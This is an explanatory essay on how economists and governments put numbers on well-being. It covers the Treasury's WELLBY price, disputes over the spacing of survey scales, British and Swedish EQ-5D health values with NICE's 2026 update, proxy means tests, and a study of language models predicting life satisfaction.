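HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets a standard price for a WELLBY rather than leaving each analyst to choose a value for b. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Its price is £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, all in 2019 prices. If a council's singing groups raise 500 people's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, they produce 500 × 0.2 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million before discounting the second year.

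The lower figure comes from health policy. The government valued a QALY, a year of life in full health, at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their satisfaction at about 8 on average, and the reviewers assumed that a life rated 1 is about as bad for the person as being dead. A QALY then corresponds to seven points of satisfaction for a year, so one point for a year is worth £70,158 / 7, or about £10,023.

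The assumption that people are indifferent between living and dying at 1 has little support. A small British study put that point nearer to 2, which would raise the price to £11,693. The reviewers chose 1 partly because the number of people who answer 2 or less is far higher than the number who take their own lives. But people can have reasons to go on living, such as their children, that don't depend on how satisfied they are.

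The upper figure rests on the experiment in the last row of the table, in which 282 people each made ten choices involving income and life satisfaction. The value of the QALY also comes from a survey of what people would pay, in that case for safety. Both ends of the range therefore depend on stated preferences, which wellbeing valuation was supposed to make unnecessary. Analysts use satisfaction data to estimate how many points a project adds, but the price of a point comes mainly from what people say they would give up. The reviewers found some independent support in a study in which losing about £9,000 (£10,246 in 2019 prices) lowered satisfaction by one point for a year.

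They also wanted prices that agreed with those the government already used. This is sensible for an office that has to compare a clinic with a road, but it means the new price's agreement with existing ones is no evidence that it is right. In a footnote, the reviewers admit that the standard price values moving into a job at only about £7,000, which is much less than the wages it brings and possibly too little. If unemployment lowers satisfaction by 0.7 points, a year of unemployment is valued at £9,100 using the WELLBY price. With the same estimate of the harm, the first economist's equation gives £233,000 on top of the worker's old income, about 25 times as much.

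The Treasury tells analysts to price only effects that they have good reason to think a policy caused, preferably using evidence from randomised trials or from events that affect similar groups differently. In one of its examples, researchers matched satisfaction surveys to records of flooding among a water company's customers. At the WELLBY price, avoiding sewage inside a home was worth £145,220 per property, compared with £101,500 when people said what they would pay. For sewage outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury suggests that the first method gives higher values because it uses data from people who were actually flooded, while the second relies on answers about a hypothetical risk. The researchers warned that unrecorded differences between the households might also have affected the result.

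The £13,000 is still the official figure, and analysts adjust it for later years. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. The 2026 Green Book refers readers to the 2021 guidance for the latest value. An MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no new edition (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Researchers have meanwhile used the WELLBY. For example, Dayson, Wilson and Leather (2026), in *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, valued a national programme in England that refers people with poor mental health to outdoor activities.

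### Stretching the scale

Using a single price per point means assuming that all points are the same size. The Treasury acknowledges that studies of this kind assume a rise from 3 to 4 does a person as much good as a rise from 7 to 8. But the scores may be only ordinal, showing which of two levels is higher but not by how much.

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this uncertainty threatens almost every finding from such surveys, including which of two groups is happier. In an invented example, two people who live near a park rate their lives 4 and 8, while two who live elsewhere give 5 and 6. The park group has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 is large and the steps above 6 are small, the scores 4, 5, 6 and 8 could stand for 2, 5, 6 and 7 units of satisfaction. The order of the scores is the same, but the park group's average is now 4.5,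 below the other group's 5.5.

This works because the park group is more spread out. It has the least satisfied person and also the most satisfied one, so the comparison depends on which end of the scale we stretch. Bond and Lang's general argument applies the same idea to whole populations. Suppose satisfaction in each group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. Replacing every level h with exp(k·h), where k is positive, keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. Each group's average becomes

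exp(kμ + ½k²σ²).

The σ² term grows faster than the other term as k rises, so the more varied group eventually has the higher average, even if its original mean was lower. If its original mean was higher, stretching the bottom of the scale instead can give it the lower average. Two groups almost never have exactly the same spread, so some stretch will almost always reverse their order.

The stretch may have to be extreme, though. If the means are 7 and 6.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, k has to be more than 0.8. At k = 1, the step from 9 to 10 is about 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1, and it is hard to believe that anyone answers a survey that way.

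Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, make this their main reply and give a simple test of whether any respacing of the scores could reverse a regression result. For each score, the researcher runs a separate regression to see whether a factor makes people more or less likely to answer at or below it. If the effect has the same direction at every score, no respacing can change the sign of the overall result. The park fails this test because people near it are more likely to answer 4 or lower but less likely to answer 6 or lower. If the other two people had answered 3 and 6 instead of 5 and 6, the park group would have been ahead however we spaced the scores.

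Kaiser and Vendrik applied the test to German survey data and found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of personal characteristics. A result that passes could still be wrong if people who tick the same box differ a great deal, but Kaiser and Vendrik call that possibility speculative because the survey contains no evidence of it.

### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Vendrik's reply depends on how people actually use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure departures from even spacing with a number, C. They take the gaps between neighbouring scores, calculate their standard deviation, and divide it by the largest standard deviation the gaps could have:

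C = SD(gaps) / maximum SD(gaps).

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if one gap takes up the whole scale. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps, which average one point each and have a maximum standard deviation of 3. If five of the gaps are 1.6 points and five are 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.6 and C is 0.2. A C of 0.2 therefore allows some gaps to be four times as large as others.

C can also measure how fragile a result is. The two groups in the park example become equal if we widen the step from 4 to 5 to 1.38 points, narrow each step between 6 and 8 to 0.69, and make all the others 1.03. These changes give a C of only 0.06, so the park's apparent benefit would be very fragile.

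In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to find out what values of C are realistic. After rating their satisfaction, respondents saw a line with a slider for each score. They moved the sliders until the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale. The end points were fixed and the other sliders started in random places, so respondents couldn't just leave them evenly spaced. Respondents also had to show they understood the task and spend at least a minute on it.

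The average C among the 883 people who passed the checks was 0.17, after adjustments for those who hadn't moved the sliders far enough and those who said they had meant to space them equally. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Age, income and other personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the differences between people.

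The task was demanding, and sliders left in random places would have given an average C of about 0.3, so some of the 0.17 may reflect clumsy placement. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore compared the slider task with three other methods. In one, they told a random half of respondents to treat the steps as equal and compared the two halves' answers, which gave a C of 0.12. In another, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which gave 0.14. The same method gave 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys. A separate study that asked people directly how large each gap felt gave 0.12. All of the methods suggest that the steps are somewhat uneven, but far less stretched than the bell curves required.

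If people's departures from even spacing are as haphazard as the slider results suggest, many should cancel out in a large sample. But the height and weight figures show departures about as large in the pattern of a whole group, so it would be risky to count on them cancelling out. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of C between 0.15 and 0.20 as the plausible range.

### Firm signs and loose sizes

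Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested published research on well-being. They found 97 papers that met their criteria in 30 leading economics journals from January 2010 to May 2025. The data or code for 24 were missing or protected, but they reproduced the other 73, which contained 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient, they searched for the smallest departure from even spacing that would reverse its sign.

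About 60% of the signs can be reversed if any spacing is allowed, and about 25% can be reversed within the plausible range of C. Because 81% of the coefficients belonged to background factors that the papers included in their calculations but didn't print, the 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of economists' conclusions about well-being are doubtful. Plausible spacing reversed almost none of the results that the papers' authors discussed and found statistically significant at the 5% level.

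Some of those results can still lose statistical significance. Plausible spacing could make results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 insignificant about 85% of the time, while nearly all results with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any spacing. Signs were also harder to reverse in studies that used natural experiments. The problem also affects research on trust and attitudes to risk. In the five leading economics journals, some spacing could reverse 58% of the signs for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk, compared with 41% for well-being.

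Bond and Lang were therefore right that many findings can be reversed in principle, but the main ones mostly hold under any spacing that people are likely to use. The sizes of the effects depend much more on the spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared unemployment and income in nine of the studies. Under plausible spacing, the average ratio of the two effects, c/b, could be anywhere from 2 to 5. For a worker who earns £25,000, a ratio of 2 means that £185,000 a year would make up for unemployment, and a ratio of 5 means £3.7 million.

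More data wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Kaiser and Lepinteur also analysed answers from more than 1.2 million Americans who rated their lives between 2008 and 2017. Unemployment goes with lower ratings and higher income with higher ones, however the points on the scale are spaced. With even spacing, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing a C of up to 0.2 gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. If any spacing is allowed, the bottom of the range drops to about $80,000 and the top has no practical limit.

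A ratio becomes especially unstable when the effect of income is small, because the economist divides by that effect. Kaiser and Lepinteur point out that Kaiser and Vendrik's limits on such ratios hold only if the income effect can't change sign. If it can, some spacing of the response scale will bring the effect close to zero and send the price towards infinity.

The WELLBY's fixed price avoids that division but still requires every step on the scale to be equal. Suppose one project would raise 100 people from 3 to 4 for a year, and another would raise 120 people from 7 to 8. At £13,000 a point, the first is worth £1.3 million and the second £1.56 million. But if the step from 3 to 4 is 1.6 average points and the step from 7 to 8 is 0.4, as a C of 0.2 allows, the first produces 160 WELLBYs and the second 48. Both projects help people under either spacing, so a regression could correctly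 identify what improves lives and still lead a government to fund the project that does less good.

An official can sometimes manage without an exact price. The Green Book recommends calculating a switching value, the value at which a project stops being worth its cost. If a course costs £1,000 a person and raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year, it is worth funding if a WELLBY is worth at least £5,000, which is half the Treasury's lowest figure. But if a one-point step on the participants' part of the scale represents only 0.4 times as much well-being as an average step, the real gain is 0.08 points and the switching value rises to £12,500. The decision then depends on where in the Treasury's range the true price lies.

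## Whose judgement should set the value of living with an illness

The lower end of the Treasury's price range for a WELLBY comes from the value of a QALY, and QALYs depend on the value given to living with each illness. These illness values, like Joan's 0.8, usually come from members of the public who imagine being ill, so they are the clearest case of a welfare number that people construct without having had the experience it describes. We can test them because some researchers have asked people living with the illnesses much the same question.

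### From five answers to one number

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth their cost. For adults, it prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the questionnaire asks people how much difficulty they have in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, offers three levels in each area, roughly no problems, moderate problems and severe problems, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. Joan, who ticks "moderate pain" and has no other problems, is in one of these states.

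To value a state, researchers often use a method called the time trade-off. They describe the state and ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state, with death following in either case. Someone who answers eight is willing to give up two years of life to avoid the illness. If ten years at value v are worth the same as x years at a value of 1, then 10v = x, so

v = x / 10,

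and an answer of eight gives 0.8.

This question doesn't work for a state that someone considers worse than death, because she would rather have no years at all than ten years of it. For such states, researchers in newer surveys add ten years of full health before the ten years of illness. If she would accept six healthy years in place of all twenty, then 10 + 10v = 6, and v is −0.4.

In the early 1990s, researchers used the time trade-off in a large British survey. Dolan, Gudex and colleagues, in *The time trade-off method*, analysed the answers of 3,395 people. Respondents couldn't value all 243 states, so the researchers collected direct values for 42. The economist Paul Dolan then fitted a regression to those answers and used it to fill in the rest, as he described in 1997 in *Modelling valuations for health states*. His model starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem:

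value = 1 − 0.081 − (a deduction for each problem) − 0.269 if any problem is severe.

The 0.081 deduction applies to everyone who has at least one problem. Moderate pain subtracts another 0.123, so Joan's health is worth 1 − 0.081 − 0.123 = 0.796, which rounds to the 0.8 the hospital gave her. Severe pain subtracts 0.386 and also triggers the last deduction, so someone with severe pain and no other problems gets 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.269 = 0.264.

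The values for about 200 of the states come from the assumption that problems add up in the way the equation describes, not from anyone's judgement of those states, even one made by imagining them. The flat deduction for severity matters a great deal. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, report that it applies to 211 of the 243 states, and that all but one of those 211 have values below 0.5.

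### Asking people about their own health

Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, built a value set from people's judgements of their own health. They used postal surveys from the Scania region in 2004 and Stockholm County in 2006. About 45,000 people aged 18 to 80 filled in the EQ-5D, then answered a time trade-off question about their current health by marking a line from 0 to 10 years.

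The researchers fitted the same kind of regression. It starts from 0.969, because people who reported no problems in any of the five areas still valued their health slightly below 1. They may have had problems that the questionnaire doesn't cover, or that were too mild to count as moderate. Severe anxiety or depression lowers the value by 0.208, and having any severe problem lowers it by a further 0.043, which leaves 0.72. The two models give these values:

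| Health state | British public, imagining the state | Swedish public, valuing their own health |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 1 | 0.97 |
| Moderate pain only | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Severe pain only | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Severe anxiety or depression only | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Severe problems in all five areas | −0.59 | 0.34 |

The Swedish values are much higher for every illness in the table, and the order of the illnesses is also different. Severe pain is worse than severe anxiety or depression in the British values, but less bad in the Swedish values.

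Suppose a £10,000 operation would cure Joan's back pain for ten years. With the British values she gains (1 − 0.796) × 10 = 2.04 QALYs, at about £4,900 each. With the Swedish values she gains (0.969 − 0.935) × 10 = 0.34 QALYs, at about £29,000 each. An agency could reasonably approve the operation on the first figure and hesitate on the second, although Joan's pain is the same in both cases.

Some of the gap between the two columns has nothing to do with experience. The Swedish line stopped at zero, so a person could not rate her life as worse than death. The survey also included very few people in the worst states. Only 50 had the worst level of mobility, and 198 had severe problems with self-care. In the first model, severe problems with self-care came out as less bad than moderate ones, so the researchers merged the two levels. The 0.34 for the worst state is therefore little more than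 a guess. The values for severe pain and severe anxiety or depression are better supported, because they are based on answers from 2,038 and 1,322 people respectively.

Even those figures may be too high. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, point out that the people an illness has hit hardest may be the least willing or able to fill in a demanding questionnaire. Someone with severe depression who can still complete a postal survey may be coping better than most people at the same level of severity. The British and Swedish surveys also took place in different countries, more than a decade apart. Burström and colleagues advise caution for such reasons, but they found a similar pattern when they compared their values with Danish ones based on imagined states, so the gap is less likely to be mostly a difference between the British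 and the Swedes.

Other studies give some support to the change in the order of the illnesses. Brazier and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings from 3,376 patients, across eight conditions, with ratings from members of the public on the same kind of scale. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public had imagined, and pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In a Chinese survey of 120,709 people, anxiety and depression had the largest effect on how people rated their own health. But usual activities had the largest effect in an American study, and pain did in a German one.

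Dolan later tried deriving weights from happiness, using the British Household Panel Survey and new American data. According to the summary published by the Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2011), the parts of health that the EQ-5D weights most heavily may not be those that most affect people's lives.

### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the explanation is that the public is told very little about the illness. A respondent who has never been depressed reads a few words about severe depression and has to imagine the rest. She may also think about the wrong period. Brazier and colleagues suggest that people imagining blindness tend to think of going blind rather than the years of being blind that follow. People also concentrate on what the illness takes away and overlook what it leaves, so a stranger who imagines Joan's back pain probably doesn't think of the choir.

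Patients don't always interpret questions as the questionnaire's designers intended. Brazier and colleagues mention a person with a spinal cord injury who, when asked about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". This person could get around perfectly well and so might report few problems with mobility. The public would then be imagining a different state from the one the patient was valuing.

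People also adapt to illness in several ways. Someone with bad knees learns to use a stick, or gives up football for a sport easier on the joints. Someone else comes to care less about sport and more about friends. A third expects less from life. People generally underestimate how far they would adapt to physical conditions. But there is some evidence that people who have had mental health problems consider them worse than other people do, perhaps because it is harder to get used to a low mood than to a bad leg.

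Scale norming may add to the gap, for example if an eighty-year-old woman calls her health good because it is good for her age. The time trade-off limits this problem, since people answer in years and a year is the same length for everyone. But they still have to imagine full health, and Brazier and colleagues think this may be as hard for someone with a long-standing lung disease as imagining the disease is for a healthy person.

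For this reason, they object to the name "experience-based" for values like the Swedish ones. A person who answers a time trade-off question about her own health is choosing between two imaginary futures, in one of which she is cured and dies sooner, rather than reporting how she feels. In Kahneman's terms, her answer is a decision utility. Suppose a man in severe pain wants to see his young daughter grow up and refuses to give up even one year. The formula gives his health a value of 1, the same as full health, despite his pain. Answers like his may partly explain why the Swedish value for severe pain is as high as 0.84.

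The Swedish survey shows that people in severe pain would give up far less of their lives to be rid of it than outsiders assume, but it doesn't show that the pain takes away only about a seventh of what makes a year worth living. To find out how bad the pain is to live with, researchers would also need to record patients' feelings through the day.

### The taxpayer and the patient

Those who favour values based on imagining an illness argue that health policy affects everyone, since everyone pays taxes and might fall ill. They think the people who fund a health service should decide what it is for, as members of an insurance scheme decide what it covers before they know who will claim.

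This is a good argument about who should set priorities, but it doesn't show that taxpayers know what the illnesses are like. A homeowner can decide how much insurance to buy and still ask a builder what a new roof would cost. Burström and colleagues add that their survey partly meets the demand, because it covered the general population and not a narrow group of patients. That is true of the whole survey, but the value of severe pain still depends mostly on the few thousand people who had it.

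OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* also points out that a time trade-off respondent thinks about her own health, whereas a taxpayer setting priorities has to think about other people's. These perspectives can lead to different answers. When researchers ask how a health service should treat people close to death, many respondents would put improving quality of life ahead of extending life. If taxpayers' authority is the reason for using their values, it seems odd to ask them only what they would want for themselves.

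The other main argument for imagined values is that using patients' values penalises those who adapt. If Joan learns to live with her pain, she values her health more highly, so a cure appears to do her less good. A patient who had coped worse would have a stronger claim to the same operation. The objection is especially serious when people have adapted by giving up hope, as Sen thought the Calcutta widows had.

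But imagined values can harm patients too. For someone with severe pain and no other problem, a year's cure gains 0.74 QALYs under the British values, and an extra year of life without a cure gains 0.26. Under the Swedish values, the cure gains only 0.13 and the extra year gains 0.84. Using patients' own values therefore weakens their claim to be cured but strengthens their claim to be kept alive. A disabled person who is content with her life has good reason to resent a calculation in which saving it counts for a quarter as much as saving someone else's. The British value for the worst state is negative, so keeping a patient in that state alive counts as a loss.

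An agency that adds up QALYs has to choose one value for each state, because using whichever value favours the patient more in each case gives impossible totals. If doctors saved the woman's life and cured her pain, she would gain 0.84 for the year of life and 0.74 for the cure, a total of 1.58 QALYs in one year, when a year in full health is worth 1. Choosing a lower value for living with an illness increases the measured benefit of curing it but reduces the measured benefit of surviving with it.

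How much weight a patient's own rating deserves depends on how she has adapted to her illness. If she has learned new skills or taken up new interests, her life really is better than a stranger would expect, and there is no good reason to ignore this. If she has stopped hoping for things that she would still want if she thought she could have them, her rating is a poorer guide. Researchers can't tell which has happened from a single number between 0 and 1, but they could learn more by also finding out what she can do, how she feels during an ordinary day and how eagerly she would take a cure. People who have recovered from an illness could also help because they have known both states, though they may remember the worst moments better than the rest of the illness.

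Brazier and colleagues discuss a compromise in which the public is still asked, but is first told what patients say. This respects both taxpayers' authority and patients' knowledge. Somebody still has to decide what to tell respondents, and that decision could affect the results. Respondents who learn that most patients feel better after a few years will probably give life with the illness a higher value, but they may not if they learn that patients feel better partly because they have stopped expecting to work or travel.

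Governments differ on whose values to use. NICE requires values from a representative sample of the public, whereas Sweden's reimbursement agency has recommended since 2003 that analysts prefer the values of people who have the condition. Ten years later, however, Burström and colleagues found that most analysts in Sweden were using the British value set, partly because no Swedish one existed.

### Britain's new values

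By the 2020s NICE was using judgements about illness that people had made some thirty years earlier. A newer version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, had come into wide use, with five levels in each area instead of three, which makes 3,125 health states. Researchers published an English value set for it in 2018, but NICE declined to use the value set after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling.

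Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) produced the replacement in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed 1,200 adults across the four UK nations, nearly all by video, and used the time trade-off to value 102 states, which respondents again had to imagine. Respondents could flag answers they wanted to reconsider, and the researchers left those out. They again used a regression to estimate the other values. Anxiety and depression now count for more than in the old set, as do problems with usual activities. This brings the British values a little closer to those of people who judge their own health, although according to OHE pain remains the public's biggest concern.

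The value of the worst state has hardly changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but most of the states in between now have higher values. Biz and colleagues report that the average across all states rose from 0.14 in the old set to 0.32 in the new one. Milder states had less room to rise, so the values are also closer together.

In an invented example, a migraine drug raises a patient's health from 0.60 to 0.80 on the old values, but from 0.72 to 0.85 on the new ones. The gain per year falls from 0.20 to 0.13 QALYs. If the drug costs £4,000 a year, its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £30,800. If a cancer drug gives someone an extra year of life in the state that used to be worth 0.60, that year now counts as 0.72 QALYs instead of 0.60, and the drug's cost per QALY falls by a sixth.

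NICE commissioned a test of how large such effects would be in practice. Biz and colleagues took 39 decisions that NICE had made between 2016 and 2024, converted the old values in the economic models to new ones, and left everything else alone. The results were as follows:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +14% | −12% |
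| Other conditions, without extending life | 11 | −37% | +59% |

The second group included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis and sleep apnoea. Results were mixed for another 11 decisions, which were about life-extending medicines for conditions other than cancer, and the cost per QALY fell in seven.

A rise of 59% is large enough to change decisions. In April, NICE (2026) began using a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, after the government decided to raise it. A medicine that cost £25,000 per QALY on the old values would cost nearly £40,000 on the new ones, which is above that range.

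NICE gives several reasons to treat the figure with caution. It comes from only 11 decisions, and most of the medicines had produced very small gains to begin with, so a modest price cut could offset much of the increase. NICE also concludes from confidential price data that patients are unlikely to lose access to many such treatments. But it accepts that the change may disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It plans to brief its committees on these groups and remind committee members that they can be flexible.

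After the results came out, NICE (2026) consulted the public from 15 April to 13 May, during which it said it wouldn't reopen earlier decisions merely because of the new values. It adopted the values in an interim statement on 27 August. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar, 2026) confirms that they apply from that date to the standard analyses for adults. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, reports that the association checked 71 appraisals and found the same pattern as NICE. The association warns that patients could lose access to some medicines and wants NICE to monitor the effects. Its members also stand to lose sales, but the direction of the effect isn't in dispute.

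The change of values on 27 August altered how patients' answers are scored, but not how severe their migraines are, how well treatments work or which boxes they will tick on the questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues scored the same answers, from 7,169 adults in England in 2017, with both sets of values. The average was 0.833 with the old values and 0.891 with the new ones.

NICE describes the new value set as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. This is plausible as a claim about the public's preferences, since the sample is current and the researchers checked their data more carefully. It is harder to say whether the values reflect illness more accurately. Cheng and colleagues note that no external standard exists to check them against, and that the old and new sets may differ because of the questionnaire, the interviews or the modelling, as well as people's views.

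Researchers could at least compare the new values with patients' experience by following people through a year of treatment for migraine or psoriasis, asking them regularly how they feel and what they would give up to keep the improvement. If patients value the improvement much more than the 2026 figures imply, committees would have a reason to use the flexibility that NICE has promised them. If they don't, the old values probably exaggerated what such treatments were worth to patients.

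## Whether well-being can be predicted without asking the person

Joan fills in the questionnaire for the hospital's 0.8 for her health, although strangers' judgements determine the score. The council's 6.1 for her life satisfaction uses no answers from her. The same kind of regression can give an economist the average effect needed to put a money value on unemployment, but it is much worse at telling a council which particular residents are struggling.

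Many governments already choose whom to help by prediction, though they usually predict what a household spends and not how satisfied its members are.

### Proxy means tests

Where few people have payslips or tax records, officials can't look up who is poor, and asking every household about everything it eats and buys would be slow and expensive. They can use a proxy means test instead. Researchers question a sample of households in detail and regress their spending on things that are easier to check, such as housing quality, schooling and possessions. Officials then record those things for every household and score it with the regression's weights. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests to target social programmes.

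Suppose the regression gives

ln(spending) = 0.6 + 0.4 · (metal roof) + 0.2 · (radio) − 0.1 · (number of children),

with spending in dollars per person per day. A couple with four children, a metal roof and a radio score 0.8, which corresponds to about $2.23. Their neighbours have four children, a thatched roof and no radio, so they score 0.2, or about $1.22. If the poverty line is $1.50, only the neighbours get the grant. But if the first couple's harvest failed this year, they may be the hungrier household, and the roof won't show it.

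Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, tried several versions of the test on data from nine African countries. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) gives their average errors for a basic version. It missed about 72% of poor households (the exclusion error), and about 37% of the households it classed as poor were not (the inclusion error). The test is therefore much better at excluding people who don't need help than at finding those who do.

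The detailed survey behind the test can be wrong as well. *A very poor means test?* estimates that misreported spending raises targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent when a programme uses a poverty line of $1.25 a day. Misreporting makes little difference when the programme takes a fixed share of households, such as the poorest 30 per cent, because it hardly changes how households rank.

### Why the worst off disappear

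VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes*, which summarises the African study, explains that a standard regression tends to overestimate the living standards of the poorest and underestimate those of the richest. This comes from the method, whatever the researchers are predicting.

Let y be a person's actual score and ŷ the prediction. The difference between them is an error, e, so y = ŷ + e. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. If the errors still rose or fell with the predictions, different weights would make them smaller, so at the best fit the two are uncorrelated. Their variances then add up:

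Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e).

R² is the share of the variance that the regression accounts for, Var(ŷ) / Var(y). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so

SD(ŷ) = √R² × SD(y).

If R² is 0.3, the predictions spread only √0.3, or about 55%, as widely as people's actual scores.

Suppose residents' life satisfaction averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and a model predicts it with an R² of 0.3. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 1.1, and residents who would answer 3 get an average prediction of about 5.8 (7 + 0.3 × (3 − 7)). If the answers and the predictions both follow bell curves, about one resident in 15 would answer below 4, but only about one in 300 has a prediction below 4. An official who used the predictions to look for people in serious trouble would conclude that there were almost none in the town.

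Bunching doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the official could help the households with the lowest predictions instead of using a fixed cut-off. If the poorest 16% of households count as poor and R² is 0.3, a fixed cut-off misses about 87% of them, while giving the grants to the 16% with the lowest predictions misses about 58%. The second figure is still high because the regression has too little information about each household, and changing the cut-off doesn't add any.

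Brown and her co-authors found that methods focused on the poor generally did better than the standard regression. One such method, quantile regression, can estimate what the poorer households with a given set of possessions spend, rather than the average for all households with those possessions. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* keeps the predictions but argues against treating them as true incomes when deciding who gets how much.

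A third approach is to predict which households a community would choose as its poorest. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) fitted a model to choices that communities in Burkina Faso and Indonesia had made. On average, the model matched other communities' choices better than a proxy means test did. That is partly because the study treated the community's choice as the true measure of poverty, whereas a proxy means test is designed to predict spending. But the model's definition of poverty does at least come from poor households' neighbours, who may know about a failed harvest, for example.

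### Four language models and 64,000 people

Large language models are trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. That text includes a great deal about what makes people happy or miserable, so researchers have asked whether a model could estimate a person's satisfaction from a short description, without being fitted to survey responses.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues tested this with World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers into a profile covering such things as age, income, health, religion, trust in government and how free the person felt. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. For comparison,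 they fitted ordinary regressions to 80% of the sample and tested every method on the other 20%.

The regressions were wrong by 1.37 points on average, compared with 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, with Claude in between. The researchers point out that the largest gap between a language model and the regressions, 0.43 points, is about the size of the effect of unemployment or marriage on satisfaction. That comparison overstates the gap, because errors about individuals can partly cancel out in a group, while the effect of unemployment is already an average. The regressions also had the advantage of drawing on the actual satisfaction scores of some 51,000 people from the same survey, while the language models had no such scores.

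All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or less, and their smallest for people between 6 and 8. This is expected of the regressions, because least-squares predictions bunch around the average. The language models had the same problem more severely, even though they weren't fitted to the data by least squares. Asking a model for its single best guess probably encourages safe answers near the middle.

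The models usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly but misjudged its size. They exaggerated how much poor health and unemployment lower satisfaction. They also overestimated the effect of education, which makes little difference once income, health and marriage are taken into account, and underestimated the effects of income and people's sense of freedom. In the survey, satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models' predictions rose at nearly the same rate in both.

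Differences between countries almost vanished in the models' predictions. After adjusting for personal characteristics, the researchers found that people's average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, with Mexico, Colombia and Peru near the top and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe near the bottom. The models placed most countries within 0.5 points of the United States, and Llama placed most within 0.2, even though the profiles named the country. The models' errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries and those with fewer internet users, which suggests that the training data includes too little text from these places.

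Some of the range in the survey scores may reflect how people in different countries use the scale. The researchers argue that the differences are genuine because they recur from survey to survey, but a national habit of scoring high or low would recur too. A council or aid agency could not tell from these results exactly how far the models understate the differences in people's lives. But it is hard to believe that Ethiopians and Americans with similar incomes and health differ as little as the models imply.

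### Unicorns, dinosaurs and a missing fact

To find out how the models arrived at such predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used another model to write fake research papers with invented findings. One example was that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives, and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They gave these papers to the models, then added a clause to people's profiles. The clause mentioned the unicorn voices, the dinosaur, or one of five things in between that the papers had not discussed, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

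For GPT, Gemma and Llama, predicted satisfaction fell smoothly as the wording of the five new clauses moved from unicorn voices towards the dinosaur. The clauses should have made no difference if the models had used only the reported findings. The slope reversed when the fake papers claimed the opposite, and disappeared when the papers were about something unrelated. Claude's predictions followed the same trend, but too weakly to distinguish from chance.

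The researchers conclude that the models rely on similar wording and don't understand the concepts. The experiment clearly shows that similarity matters. It is less clear that this is a failure, because someone who had read that pet dinosaurs make people miserable, and knew nothing else about such pets, might reasonably have doubts about a pet dragon. The education result is better evidence of a problem. People often write about education and success together, and the models seem to have inferred from this association an effect on satisfaction that the survey doesn't support.

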